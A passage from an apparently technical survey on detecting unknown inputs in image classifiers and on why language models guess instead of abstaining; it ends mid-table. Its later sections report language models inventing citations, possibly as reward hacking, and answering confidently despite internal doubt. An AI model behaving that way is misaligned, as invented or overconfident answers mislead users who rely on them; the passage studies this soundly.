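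Temperature can still change the ranking of inputs whose logits form different patterns. At T = 1, the logits 5, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 98.7%, slightly more than the 98.2% from 6, 2 and −8. At T = 10 the order reverses, with 45% and 52%. At a low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the largest logit's lead over the runner-up. At a high temperature it is roughly

1/K + (z_max − z̄) / (KT),

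where K is the number of classes and z̄ is the average logit, so it depends on the lead over the average.

ODIN combines a high softmax temperature with a slight change to each input that raises the model's confidence. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to the temperature, which it describes as turning the softmax score back into logits. This is only partly true, because the score still subtracts the average logit, which removes the logits' overall level. ODIN is also hard to tune. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for plain MSP.

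The simplest way to keep the level is to use the largest logit as the score. The energy score uses all the logits:

S(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

The temperature is usually 1. S(x) is the negative of the energy, so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The table shows the scores for the two sets of logits.

| Score | Logits 10, 2, 1 | Logits 2, −6, −7 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.95% | 99.95% |
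| Softmax with T = 10 | 54% | 54% |
| Largest logit | 10 | 2 |
| Energy score | 10.0005 | 2.0005 |

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) shows that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for known inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful information. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an MSP of 1.0 to a photograph from a known class and 0.99 to an image of a house number, an unknown input. Their energy scores were 11.2 and 7.1.

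The energy score lowered that network's average FPR@95 from 51% to 33% across six sets of unknown images. AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 on average, and it fell on textures and house numbers. The benefit was therefore mostly near the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score follows the probability density of the inputs, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this, since it doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. The score works because training tends to raise it for known inputs as a side effect. If training could move the logits directly, each step would raise the correct one and lower the others by the same total. For example, moving three logits from 0, 0 and 0 to 2, −1 and −1 leaves their average unchanged but raises the energy score from 1.1 to 2.1.

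The energy score doesn't fix overconfidence far from the training data. For the network with one input x and logits x and −x, it rises from 1.1 at x = 1 to 5.0 at x = 5. It also helps little with near unknowns. In Li and colleagues' tests of a standard ResNet-50, the energy score accepted 78% of images from new ImageNet classes, compared with 77% for MSP. It accepted 59% of texture images, which are far unknowns, while MSP accepted 66%. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the energy score is also more sensitive than MSP to image quality.

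### Scores computed from the features

With h for an input's features and μ_k for the average features of class k, the full formula for the Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

The covariance matrix Σ records how the features vary within the known classes, including which ones rise and fall together. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an input that is 2 above the class average on both has a squared distance of 4.2. An input that is 2 above on one and 2 below on the other has a squared distance of 80, because that combination almost never occurs in the training data.

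The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that a class has any particular shape. It uses the distance to the k-th closest training example in feature space:

S(x) = −|h − h_(k)|.

The system has to store the training features and search them for each new input. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each, so the full set takes up about 10 gigabytes.

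Both scores avoid softmax, so they can detect unusual features even when one logit is far above the rest. But they still miss unknown inputs with familiar features, and they are even more sensitive to poor image quality than the energy score is.

A more accurate model of the known features doesn't necessarily detect unknown inputs better. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known inputs spread around 0 and unknown inputs spread around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that measures distance from 0, the true center of the known inputs, reaches an AUROC of 0.86. One that measures distance from a point far to the left models the data very poorly but reaches 0.92, because it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar.

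The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance measured on ImageNet with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. As they did, the model fitted known images less well but got steadily better at detecting new classes. Nobody could have counted on this improvement in advance, because the best covariance depends on where the unknown inputs lie.

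Some adjustments use only known data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, kept only the directions in which the training images' features varied most. For convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but the score still wasn't among the best detectors. Normalising the features first made a larger difference on ImageNet, where the normalised version was the best of all scores in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the original.

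### Combining and reshaping scores

If logit-based and feature-based scores fail on different inputs, combining them should help. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to MSP after putting both on the same scale. The sum detected textures better than either score alone for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or new ImageNet classes. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was no more consistent.

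ReAct instead limits each feature to a maximum value before computing the logits, because some unknown inputs activate a few features abnormally strongly. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where it lowered average FPR@95 from 60% with the energy score alone to 44%. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ReAct lowered the energy score's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.93. They suggest it adds little to a well-trained classifier, and found the best maximum differed between collections of unknown images.

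A detector can also combine scores from several layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed a confidence score at each layer and averaged the scores from a selection of layers that always included the last. This reduced average FPR@95 on ImageNet from 42% to 31% for one version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and from 46% to 29% for another. Vision transformers trained on labelled images hardly improved, probably because their layers differ less in the information they contain.

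The method selects the layers whose combined scores are most concentrated on unlabelled known images. This is only a rule of thumb, because a score that was the same for every image would be perfectly concentrated but detect nothing. With one version of CLIP, the share of images accepted from a collection of scenery rose from 37% to 46%.

### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation targets the tendency of training to make the logits ever larger. It rescales the logit vector z to a fixed length s before computing the loss:

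loss = −log [exp(s z_y / |z|) / Σ_j exp(s z_j / |z|)],

where y is the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by four now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can lower it only by changing the vector's direction. The fixed length also caps the confidence during training. With two classes and a length of 2, the largest possible gap between the logits is 2√2, or about 2.8, which corresponds to a confidence of 94%.

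In Ye and colleagues' comparison, logit normalisation lowered average FPR@95 from 41% to 17% on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 39% on ImageNet-100, relative to MSP on an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was smaller, from 78% to 66%, and very uneven. The share of house numbers accepted fell from 81% to 52%, but for one collection of resized scenes it rose from 74% to 90%. Logit normalisation needs no outside examples and almost no extra computation, but it gives the network no information about how unknown inputs differ from known ones.

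### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about examples from outside the known classes. For a known example x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (α/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′),

averaged over the examples. The constant α sets the weight of the second term, which has the same form as the entropic open-set loss.

Retraining with outliers can greatly improve detection. Liu and colleagues briefly retrained their CIFAR-10 network with outliers from a huge collection of small web images, excluding all CIFAR images. Average FPR@95 fell from 51% to 8.5%.

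They reduced it further, to 3.3%, by using the outliers to train the energy score directly. Their method adds the penalty

max(0, a − S(x))² + max(0, S(x′) − b)²,

where a is larger than b. The penalty pushes the scores of known examples above a and those of outliers below b. This controls the overall level of the logits, which the usual loss leaves free. Accuracy on ordinary known images stayed about the same.

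Wang and colleagues found similar gains on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure raised the largest logit's average AUROC from 0.94 to 0.99. The advantage mostly disappeared with larger images and more closely related classes. The table gives the largest logit's AUROC for a ResNet-50 on easier and harder groups of unknown classes. One version of outlier exposure used photographs of places as outliers, and the other used a large, general collection of photographs.

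| Known and unknown classes | Ordinary training, easy / hard | Outliers: places, easy / hard | Outliers: general photographs, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Birds | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.70 |
| Cars | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.71 |
| Aircraft | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.67 |

They attribute the success of outlier exposure to outliers that resemble the unknown test images. They searched the known training images and the outliers together for the closest match to each test image. The closest matches to unknown images were outliers in the small benchmarks, but often known training images in the large ones. An unfamiliar bird, for example, is probably much closer to the known birds than to an outlier photograph of a street. Detection also worsened as the average distance between the outliers and the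 unknown test images grew.

The other main drawback is lower accuracy on known inputs that look different from the training images. Li and colleagues found the drop of more than 10 points by comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure, on corrupted images and two other collections with the same classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. Detection improved for most unknown collections but not for handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers.

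Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoided this loss on noisy CIFAR-10 images by training the total evidence instead of the class probabilities.

### Low-confidence training around noise

Hein and colleagues wanted to reduce confidence far from the training data without guessing what unknown inputs would look like, so they used noise images as the outliers. Half had random pixel values, and half were training images with shuffled pixels. They blurred each image and restored its contrast.

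The simpler version of their method adds the network's largest log probability on a noise image Z to the usual loss. The stronger version looks for the worst image near Z:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ max_{|u − Z| ≤ ε} max_k log p_k(u).

Each pixel of u must stay within ε of the corresponding pixel of Z, where ε was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact search is impractical, so the method takes 40 small steps towards higher confidence and trains on the result. Training therefore takes about as much computation as adversarial training. The table shows FPR@95 for the CIFAR-10 network.

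| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training around noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| House numbers | 78% | 15% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| Classrooms | 67% | 68% | 68% |

Training on noise alone left high-confidence images close to the noise, and adding the search removed most of them. Both versions also helped greatly with house numbers, but not with photographs of new objects or classrooms, whose features are more like those of the known classes. The error rate on known images was 8.9% with ordinary training and 8.4% with training around noise, so the method didn't reduce accuracy.

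Training around noise also gave some protection against deliberate changes to known images. The network's average confidence on images altered to mislead it fell from 100% to 63%, although it hadn't been trained on any of them. But the method can't remove the high confidence that the ReLU theorem predicts. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence on noise by multiplying the pixel values, although the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45. For the CIFAR-100 network, the factor didn't change.

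### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

A single network's 50% confidence has two possible meanings. The photograph may be ambiguous, or the training data may not determine the answer. An ensemble of separately trained networks can help tell these apart. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over one network's parameters. Write H for entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability. The uncertainty then splits into two parts:

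H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement.

If two networks each assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and their disagreement is 0. If one assigns 99% to "cat" and the other assigns 99% to "dog", the average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is 0.64. A detector that uses disagreement can therefore accept an ambiguous photograph of a known class and still reject an input on which the networks disagree.

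Averaging predictions over plausible weights can also limit confidence far from the data. Suppose the gap between two logits is wx, and the training data leave w uncertain, normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single network with w = 2 approaches 100% confidence as x grows. The averaged prediction approaches only 97.7%, the probability that w is positive.

This example also illustrates Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about the parameters shrinks as the known data grow. Four times as much training data would typically halve the standard deviation of w, which would raise the limit to 99.997%. In their three-class test, they trained only a Bayesian last layer, on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. As they added training data, the layer's detection performance fell towards that of a single set of weights.

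The argument is strongest for a layer like this one, because enough known examples fix its weights and therefore its answers everywhere. A whole network is more flexible, so even unlimited known data determine its answers only where known inputs occur. Separately trained networks may therefore still disagree on other inputs, but this depends on their architecture and training and is not guaranteed.

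The gains are modest; Pearce and colleagues estimate them at 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as one network, in training and in use. Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, as when the fooling pictures misled three networks at once.

### Training against background cues

Ye and colleagues tried to make a network respond less to backgrounds. Before a convolutional network averages its features over the whole picture, it has a separate list of features for each region. They applied the last layer to each region's list in the training images, and treated a region as background if the correct class got a very low probability there. In a picture of a bird, these regions might show branches or flowers.

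They then continued training with an extra penalty on the background regions:

average of max(|h_j| − μ, 0),

where h_j is the list of features for region j and μ is the length below which there is no penalty. The method resembles the objectosphere loss, which also shortens the feature vectors of background examples, but it takes those examples from the known images and needs no outside collection.

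On ImageNet-100, average FPR@95 fell from 60% to 33% with the energy score and from 68% to 42% with MSP. The table compares ReAct before and after the extra training on each set of unknown images.

| Unknown images | ReAct, ordinary training | ReAct, background training |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN) | 48% | 26% |
| Places | 47% | 37% |
| Textures | 51% | 30% |
| Wildlife (iNaturalist) | 31% | 35% |

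The largest gain was on scenes, many of which have the same kinds of background as the known images. Results on wildlife got slightly worse. This fits the method's purpose, since learning to ignore the branches around a bird doesn't teach a network to recognise that an animal is unfamiliar. Results on textures improved, but a method that trains for more compact classes did better, accepting only 8% of them as known.

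### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on repainted images, which made it rely more on shape and reduced its errors on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation also improved detection of unknown inputs.

Mixup, a form of augmentation, can make unknown inputs harder to detect. It blends two training images and their labels, so the network learns to make less confident predictions on the blend. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Mixup slightly raised accuracy but lowered average AUROC on unrelated datasets from 0.95 to 0.83 for the energy score and from 0.93 to 0.88 for MSP. They suggest that Mixup reduces the largest logits of known images, which makes them harder to distinguish from unknown ones. But the energy score's AUROC stayed at about 0.90 or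 slightly above when the known and unknown classes came from similar sources, so the harm was limited to the unrelated datasets.

Adversarial training, called robust training earlier, repeatedly alters training images to mislead the network and teaches it the correct answers for them. It reduces errors from deliberate changes, but in Song and colleagues' experiments it made ordinary detection much worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report a similar pattern from *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which compared 56 versions of ResNet-50. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from the adversarially trained versions to the standard one, then fell slightly for versions that used strong regularisation such as Mixup.

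### Certified limits on confidence

Training around noise searches for inputs that get too much confidence, but it can miss some. A certified detector comes with a proof that the confidence stays below a stated limit for every input within a given range.

For a linear score, the proof is arithmetic. In the earlier example, changing each pixel value by one step could shift the gap between the "dog" and "cat" scores by up to 5.9. A gap of 1.4 gives 80%, so to certify that an aeroplane with a gap of 0 stays below an 80% threshold, the possible shift must be less than 1.4.

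Dividing all the weights by slightly more than four would achieve this. But a real dog's gap would fall from 3 to about 0.7, which gives a confidence of 67%, and the system would reject the dog. A useful certified detector has to learn a score that responds strongly to dogs but that no small change to the input can shift far. In deep networks, exact worst cases are also hard to compute, and simple upper limits can be much too high. Hein and colleagues noted in 2018 that existing methods gave reasonable robustness guarantees only for small networks.

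They also proved a guarantee for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest training example, γ the narrowness of the bumps, and A the largest total difference between two classes' weights. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, any input more than 2.64 from all the training examples gets between 9% and 11% for each class. The guarantee covers only distant inputs, so it wouldn't prevent a near unknown from getting a confident label.

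### Does any method win throughout?

No method has performed best everywhere in the large comparisons. *OpenOOD* put many detectors through the same tests, including four that split one dataset into known and unknown classes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, its main lesson is that the best detector changes from one benchmark to the next. They also describe FD-Shifts, the failure-detection benchmark of Jaeger and others (2023), which counts both misclassified known inputs and unknown inputs as failures. Simple baselines such as MSP often remained competitive on that benchmark.

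Wang and colleagues recommend the largest logit and the energy score as the most reliable choices, but their results show that this depends on what the detector is for. With a ResNet-50, the energy score and MSP had the same average AUROC, 0.81, for new ImageNet classes and new species of birds. The energy score was better at flagging drawings and other artistic versions of known classes, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81 for MSP, but this is an advantage only if the system should reject such images.

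They also measured how often a system makes a correct decision overall, either by accepting an input and labelling it correctly or by rejecting one it would have labelled wrongly. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored slightly higher than the energy score, at 0.661 against 0.655. Outlier exposure with general photographs lowered these to 0.623 and 0.611.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which score would suit which network. They tested 22 scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, using four sets of known classes and several training methods. They grouped the collections of unknown images into near, middle and far by their distance from the known images in CLIP's feature space. The table shows the scores that most often tied for first place.

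| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong labels on known inputs | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near unknowns | Energy, largest logit | No single type |
| Middle | Distance to class averages or boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
| Far unknowns | Distance to class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Scores based on unusual feature directions, pNML |

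Reconstruction error measures how much information a detector loses when it describes an input's features using only the directions common among known inputs. The pNML score estimates how much the prediction could change if the network also learned from the new input.

They attribute the pattern to how the features are arranged. In their convolutional networks, the features of each class clustered tightly around an average that lined up with the last layer's weights for that class, so distances to those averages and to the boundaries between classes helped identify unknown inputs. The transformers' features were less neatly arranged in this way, and scores based on unusual directions in the features did better.

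Using only measurements of this arrangement, they predicted a shortlist of about eight scores for another convolutional network. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%. But the prediction did not carry over to 47 ImageNet networks, where a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

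### How the remedies compare

The final table compares the remedies by failure. For overconfidence, "helps" means that a remedy lowers unjustified confidence or makes unknown inputs easier to separate by score. Small changes include both deliberate changes and loss of image quality. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described so far measured the effect. Most changes to training do not address the missing reject option, because the network still chooses only among known classes and needs a separate threshold to reject inputs.

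| Remedy | Overconfidence | No reject option | Non-semantic features | Small changes | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect | Ignores the level of the logits |
| Largest logit or energy, with a threshold | Helps | Helps | No effect | Harms | Little gain on near unknowns |
| Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour, with a threshold | Helps | Helps | No effect | Harms | Misses unknowns with familiar features |
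| OpenMax or an extra class | Helps | Helps | No effect | Untested | Limited by the features or by the choice of outside examples |
| Logit normalisation | Helps | No effect | Untested | Untested | Uneven gains |
| Outlier exposure | Helps | No effect | Untested | Harms | Needs outliers that resemble the unknowns |
| Training around noise | Helps | No effect | Untested | Helps | No gain on new kinds of object |
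| Ensembles and Bayesian methods | Helps | No effect | Untested | Untested | Modest gains; ensembles multiply the computation |
| Training against background cues | Helps | No effect | Helps | Untested | Slightly worse on wildlife |
| Training on repainted images | Untested | No effect | Helps | Helps | Extra images to prepare |
| Mixup | Harms | No effect | Untested | Untested | Worse on far unknowns |
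| Adversarial training | Harms | No effect | Untested | Helps | Accepts more unaltered unknowns |
| Certified limits on confidence | Helps | No effect | Untested | Helps | Covers only a stated range of inputs |

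## Do larger and pretrained models still fail?

Most of the networks described so far learned from one labelled dataset, and their features often left out the information that distinguishes new objects from known ones. No detection score can restore that information, but training on far more images and classes might supply it. A network that has to tell a hundred dog breeds apart needs finer features than one that only separates dogs from trucks, and some of those features should also help it distinguish foxes from dogs.

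### Does higher accuracy bring better detection?

Early evidence for this came from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which compared networks' accuracy on known classes with their AUROC for detecting unseen ones. For a small network trained in three ways on the standard benchmarks of the time, the correlation between the two was 0.95. The benchmarks probably account for part of this correlation, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, while small photographs of many kinds of object are hard on both counts.

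A larger test kept the data fixed and varied the network. All the networks classified the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unknowns came from two sets of 1,000 other classes, one closer in meaning to the known classes than the other. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for the closer set and 0.63 for the more distant one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger augmentation and other standard techniques, and used its largest logit as the detection score. The classifier beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. Much of the reported advantage of specialised open-set methods apparently came from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

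One proposed explanation for the correlation between accuracy and detection is that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of a new class. This is doubtful, since calibration on known inputs doesn't constrain confidence on unknown ones. Better features seem a more likely cause. A correlation near 1 shows only that accuracy and detection improve together, so detection could improve steadily and still be poor.

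Li and colleagues extended the comparison to 54 image models with nine types of architecture and six kinds of pretraining (training on a large general collection before the final task). They used the new classes of ImageNet-OOD as unknowns. The AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, models with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected unknowns, and the pretraining data mattered more.

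The table shows how many unknown images three of the models accepted at a threshold set to accept 95% of known ones. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images.

| Model | New ImageNet classes, MSP | New ImageNet classes, largest logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Largest DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

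The improvement is large, but even in the best case, almost half of the inputs from new classes are still accepted. To find out how much of this error came from the features, Li and colleagues compared 12 models using their "oracle", the linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unknown images. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on the new ImageNet classes was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, and this gap shrank very slowly as models grew.

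This isn't a strict limit, since a different classifier or an earlier layer might do better, and mislabelled test images may account for some of the error. But the practical detectors did worse than the oracle for every model. Much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose which directions in the features to measure. So the larger models had learned many of the useful differences, but the detectors couldn't pick them out without examples of the unknowns.

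### Can a list of other labels serve as a reject option?

Vision-language models change the task because the user supplies the classes as text. CLIP, for example, turns the image and each class name into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the image's list is to each name's. The user can change the classes without retraining the model, and so can add names for things the system should reject.

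Write s_k for the similarity between the image and name k, and τ for a small constant that sharpens the differences. The probability that the image matches one of the known names is then

P(known) = Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) / (Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) + Σ_other exp(s_k / τ)).

Suppose a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat", and the temperature τ is 0.01. If those are the only two labels, "dog" gets a probability of 98%. If the system also includes the label "fox", with a similarity of 0.30, the combined probability of "dog" and "cat" falls to about 2% and the system rejects the photograph. If the added labels are instead "table" and "aeroplane", with similarities of 0.15, they have almost no effect.

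The choice of labels matters as much in practice. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, labels suggested by a language model helped much less than the correct names of the unknown classes. A long list can also hurt, because a label such as "puppy" would take probability away from real dogs.

Other multimodal models generate text instead of comparing an image with each name. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, added a reject option to a model of this kind that classifies aerial photographs. Their method works as follows:

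1. Give the model a photograph, a list of class names with a letter for each, and a marker where the answer belongs.
2. Read the model's internal features at that marker. These features, z, depend on both the photograph and the list.
3. Normally, the model would compare z with its weights for the letters and choose the best match. Skip this step, because no letter stands for "none of these".
4. Run some reference photographs of each class through the same prompt, and average their features to get a prototype for the class.
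5. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from z to each prototype, using the covariance matrix Σ + (λ tr(Σ)/d) I, where d is the number of features, tr(Σ) is their total variance and I is the identity matrix.
6. Choose the class with the nearest prototype, or reject the photograph if its score fails a threshold.

The extra term in the fifth step adds the same variance in every direction. A few reference photographs give an unreliable estimate of Σ. Without this term, the distance would depend mostly on directions in which those photographs happen to vary very little.

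In one test, Chen and colleagues used 14 of a collection's 21 classes as known and seven as unknown. The model's confidence in its letters had an AUROC of only 0.38, so it tended to be more confident about the unknown classes than the known ones. In all four tests, which covered two collections, the prototypes had a higher AUROC (0.91 to 0.99) than the letters (0.38 to 0.96).

The features evidently contained information that the letter scores didn't capture, much as Li and colleagues found with DINOv2. But the model has only 0.8 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how well letter scores from a much larger model would work. The method also needs reference photographs, which makes it less convenient than defining classes by name alone.

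### What counts as unknown after training on the internet?

The AUROC of 0.38 came from a model that had trained on another collection of aerial photographs. When training excluded the seven unknown classes, the AUROC of the letters rose to 0.76. Chen and colleagues warn that tests in their field often take unknowns from a related collection whose classes the model has already seen. They avoid this by splitting a single collection. But their model started as a general model trained on a huge set of images and text, which probably included many aerial views, so it may have seen the seven classes before its final training.

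The same problem affects tests on ordinary photographs. In the comparison by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer detected new classes better than its accuracy would predict, but it had trained on those classes before its final training on ImageNet. Li and colleagues took their unknown images from ImageNet-21K and found that AUROC jumped for models that had trained on that dataset, while accuracy barely changed.

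If a system will mostly encounter common objects that its pretraining covered, such a high AUROC may be a fair estimate of how well it will reject them. But it is little guide to how well the system will reject an object that was absent from the pretraining data, such as a newly designed vehicle. When a model has learned from billions of web images, it is hard to check which objects were absent. DINOv2's shortfall is more striking because some of the supposedly new classes had probably appeared in its training.

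An input can now be "unknown" in two ways. It may belong to no class on the user's list, even though the model has learned a great deal about it, or it may be something the model has never encountered. A list of other labels suits the first case. In the second, the model may have no useful features for the object, and there may be no name for it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant shift in both the definition of the task and its benchmarks.

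### Why do language models guess?

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so the closest thing to an unknown input is a question that has no correct answer or that the model lacks the information to answer. Unlike an image classifier, it can answer "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and persist because later training and testing reward guessing.

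The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that we use a model's probabilities to sort statements into true and false, half of each. If it gets a share e of them wrong, then its own rate of false statements is at least

2e − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly and is well calibrated, at least about 20% of what it generates will be false. Facts without a pattern are especially hard. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

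The bound doesn't force a model to make false statements, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none. But such a model would imitate the training text very poorly. Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when its confidence is low.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses and gets six right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher, although it has made 24 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for declining.

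Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guessing model's score falls to 52 while the cautious one keeps its 70.

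### Is the grading really to blame?

The findings of *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and mixes answerable questions with ones that a model should decline, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

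In tests of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined unanswerable questions about equally often. Training models to reason at length reduced the share they declined by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one such model reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, how often it declined unanswerable questions. Its written reasoning often included doubts, but it still gave a definite answer.

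Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its later training. Abstention on most kinds of question improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The drop suggests that this reward discourages abstention, but the last stage also used different questions, so the reward may not be the only cause.

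Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account more directly, using 900 questions that asked for court cases or scientific and medical papers. Some of the works were well known, some were real but obscure, and others didn't exist, which Naboulsi checked by searching four databases for similar titles. If rewards cause models to invent citations, later training should increase invented citations most where the incentive to invent them is strongest.

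Later training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the rise didn't follow the predicted pattern. Asking for citations also made the trained models invent far more of them, and had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer. Rewards could explain this, or the models could be following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi concludes that the explanation based on rewards is possible but unproven, since only an experiment that changes the reward during training could test it conclusively. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

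Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the account altogether in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025). They argue that a transformer only continues text plausibly and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. They think better grading could teach it to write "I don't know" in certain contexts but not to recognise when that answer is right, so only an outside system that checks facts can prevent false answers. Such a system prevented all false answers in their experiments.

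This result doesn't settle the dispute, because a checker with the relevant facts would work well whatever the cause of the errors. The result also offers little help with facts that the checker lacks. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) provides evidence against the claim that models have no internal sign of what they don't know. It found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Grading could plausibly affect whether a model acts on such a signal.

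Better grading may not be enough to change what companies build. Wei Xing argues in ScienceAlert that users want confident answers and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. A company could therefore prefer a model that guesses even if every benchmark penalised guessing.

### Do current models abstain when they should?

Some benchmarks now grade in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues propose. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts points for wrong answers to factual questions but not for declining to answer. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The hallucination rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed at 8% by a model whose name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters. A small model without wide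 knowledge can therefore achieve a low rate by declining often.

A test has to check whether a model declines the right questions to separate good judgement from caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, both with an option to abstain. One included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. A model that recognises the correct answer should choose it in the first version and abstain in the second.

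The table shows results for four of the eight models. The shares of correct and wrong answers in the first version are approximations derived from the paper's overall scores.

| Model | Answer present: correct | Answer present: wrong | Answer present: abstained | Answer removed: wrong | Answer removed: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
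| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
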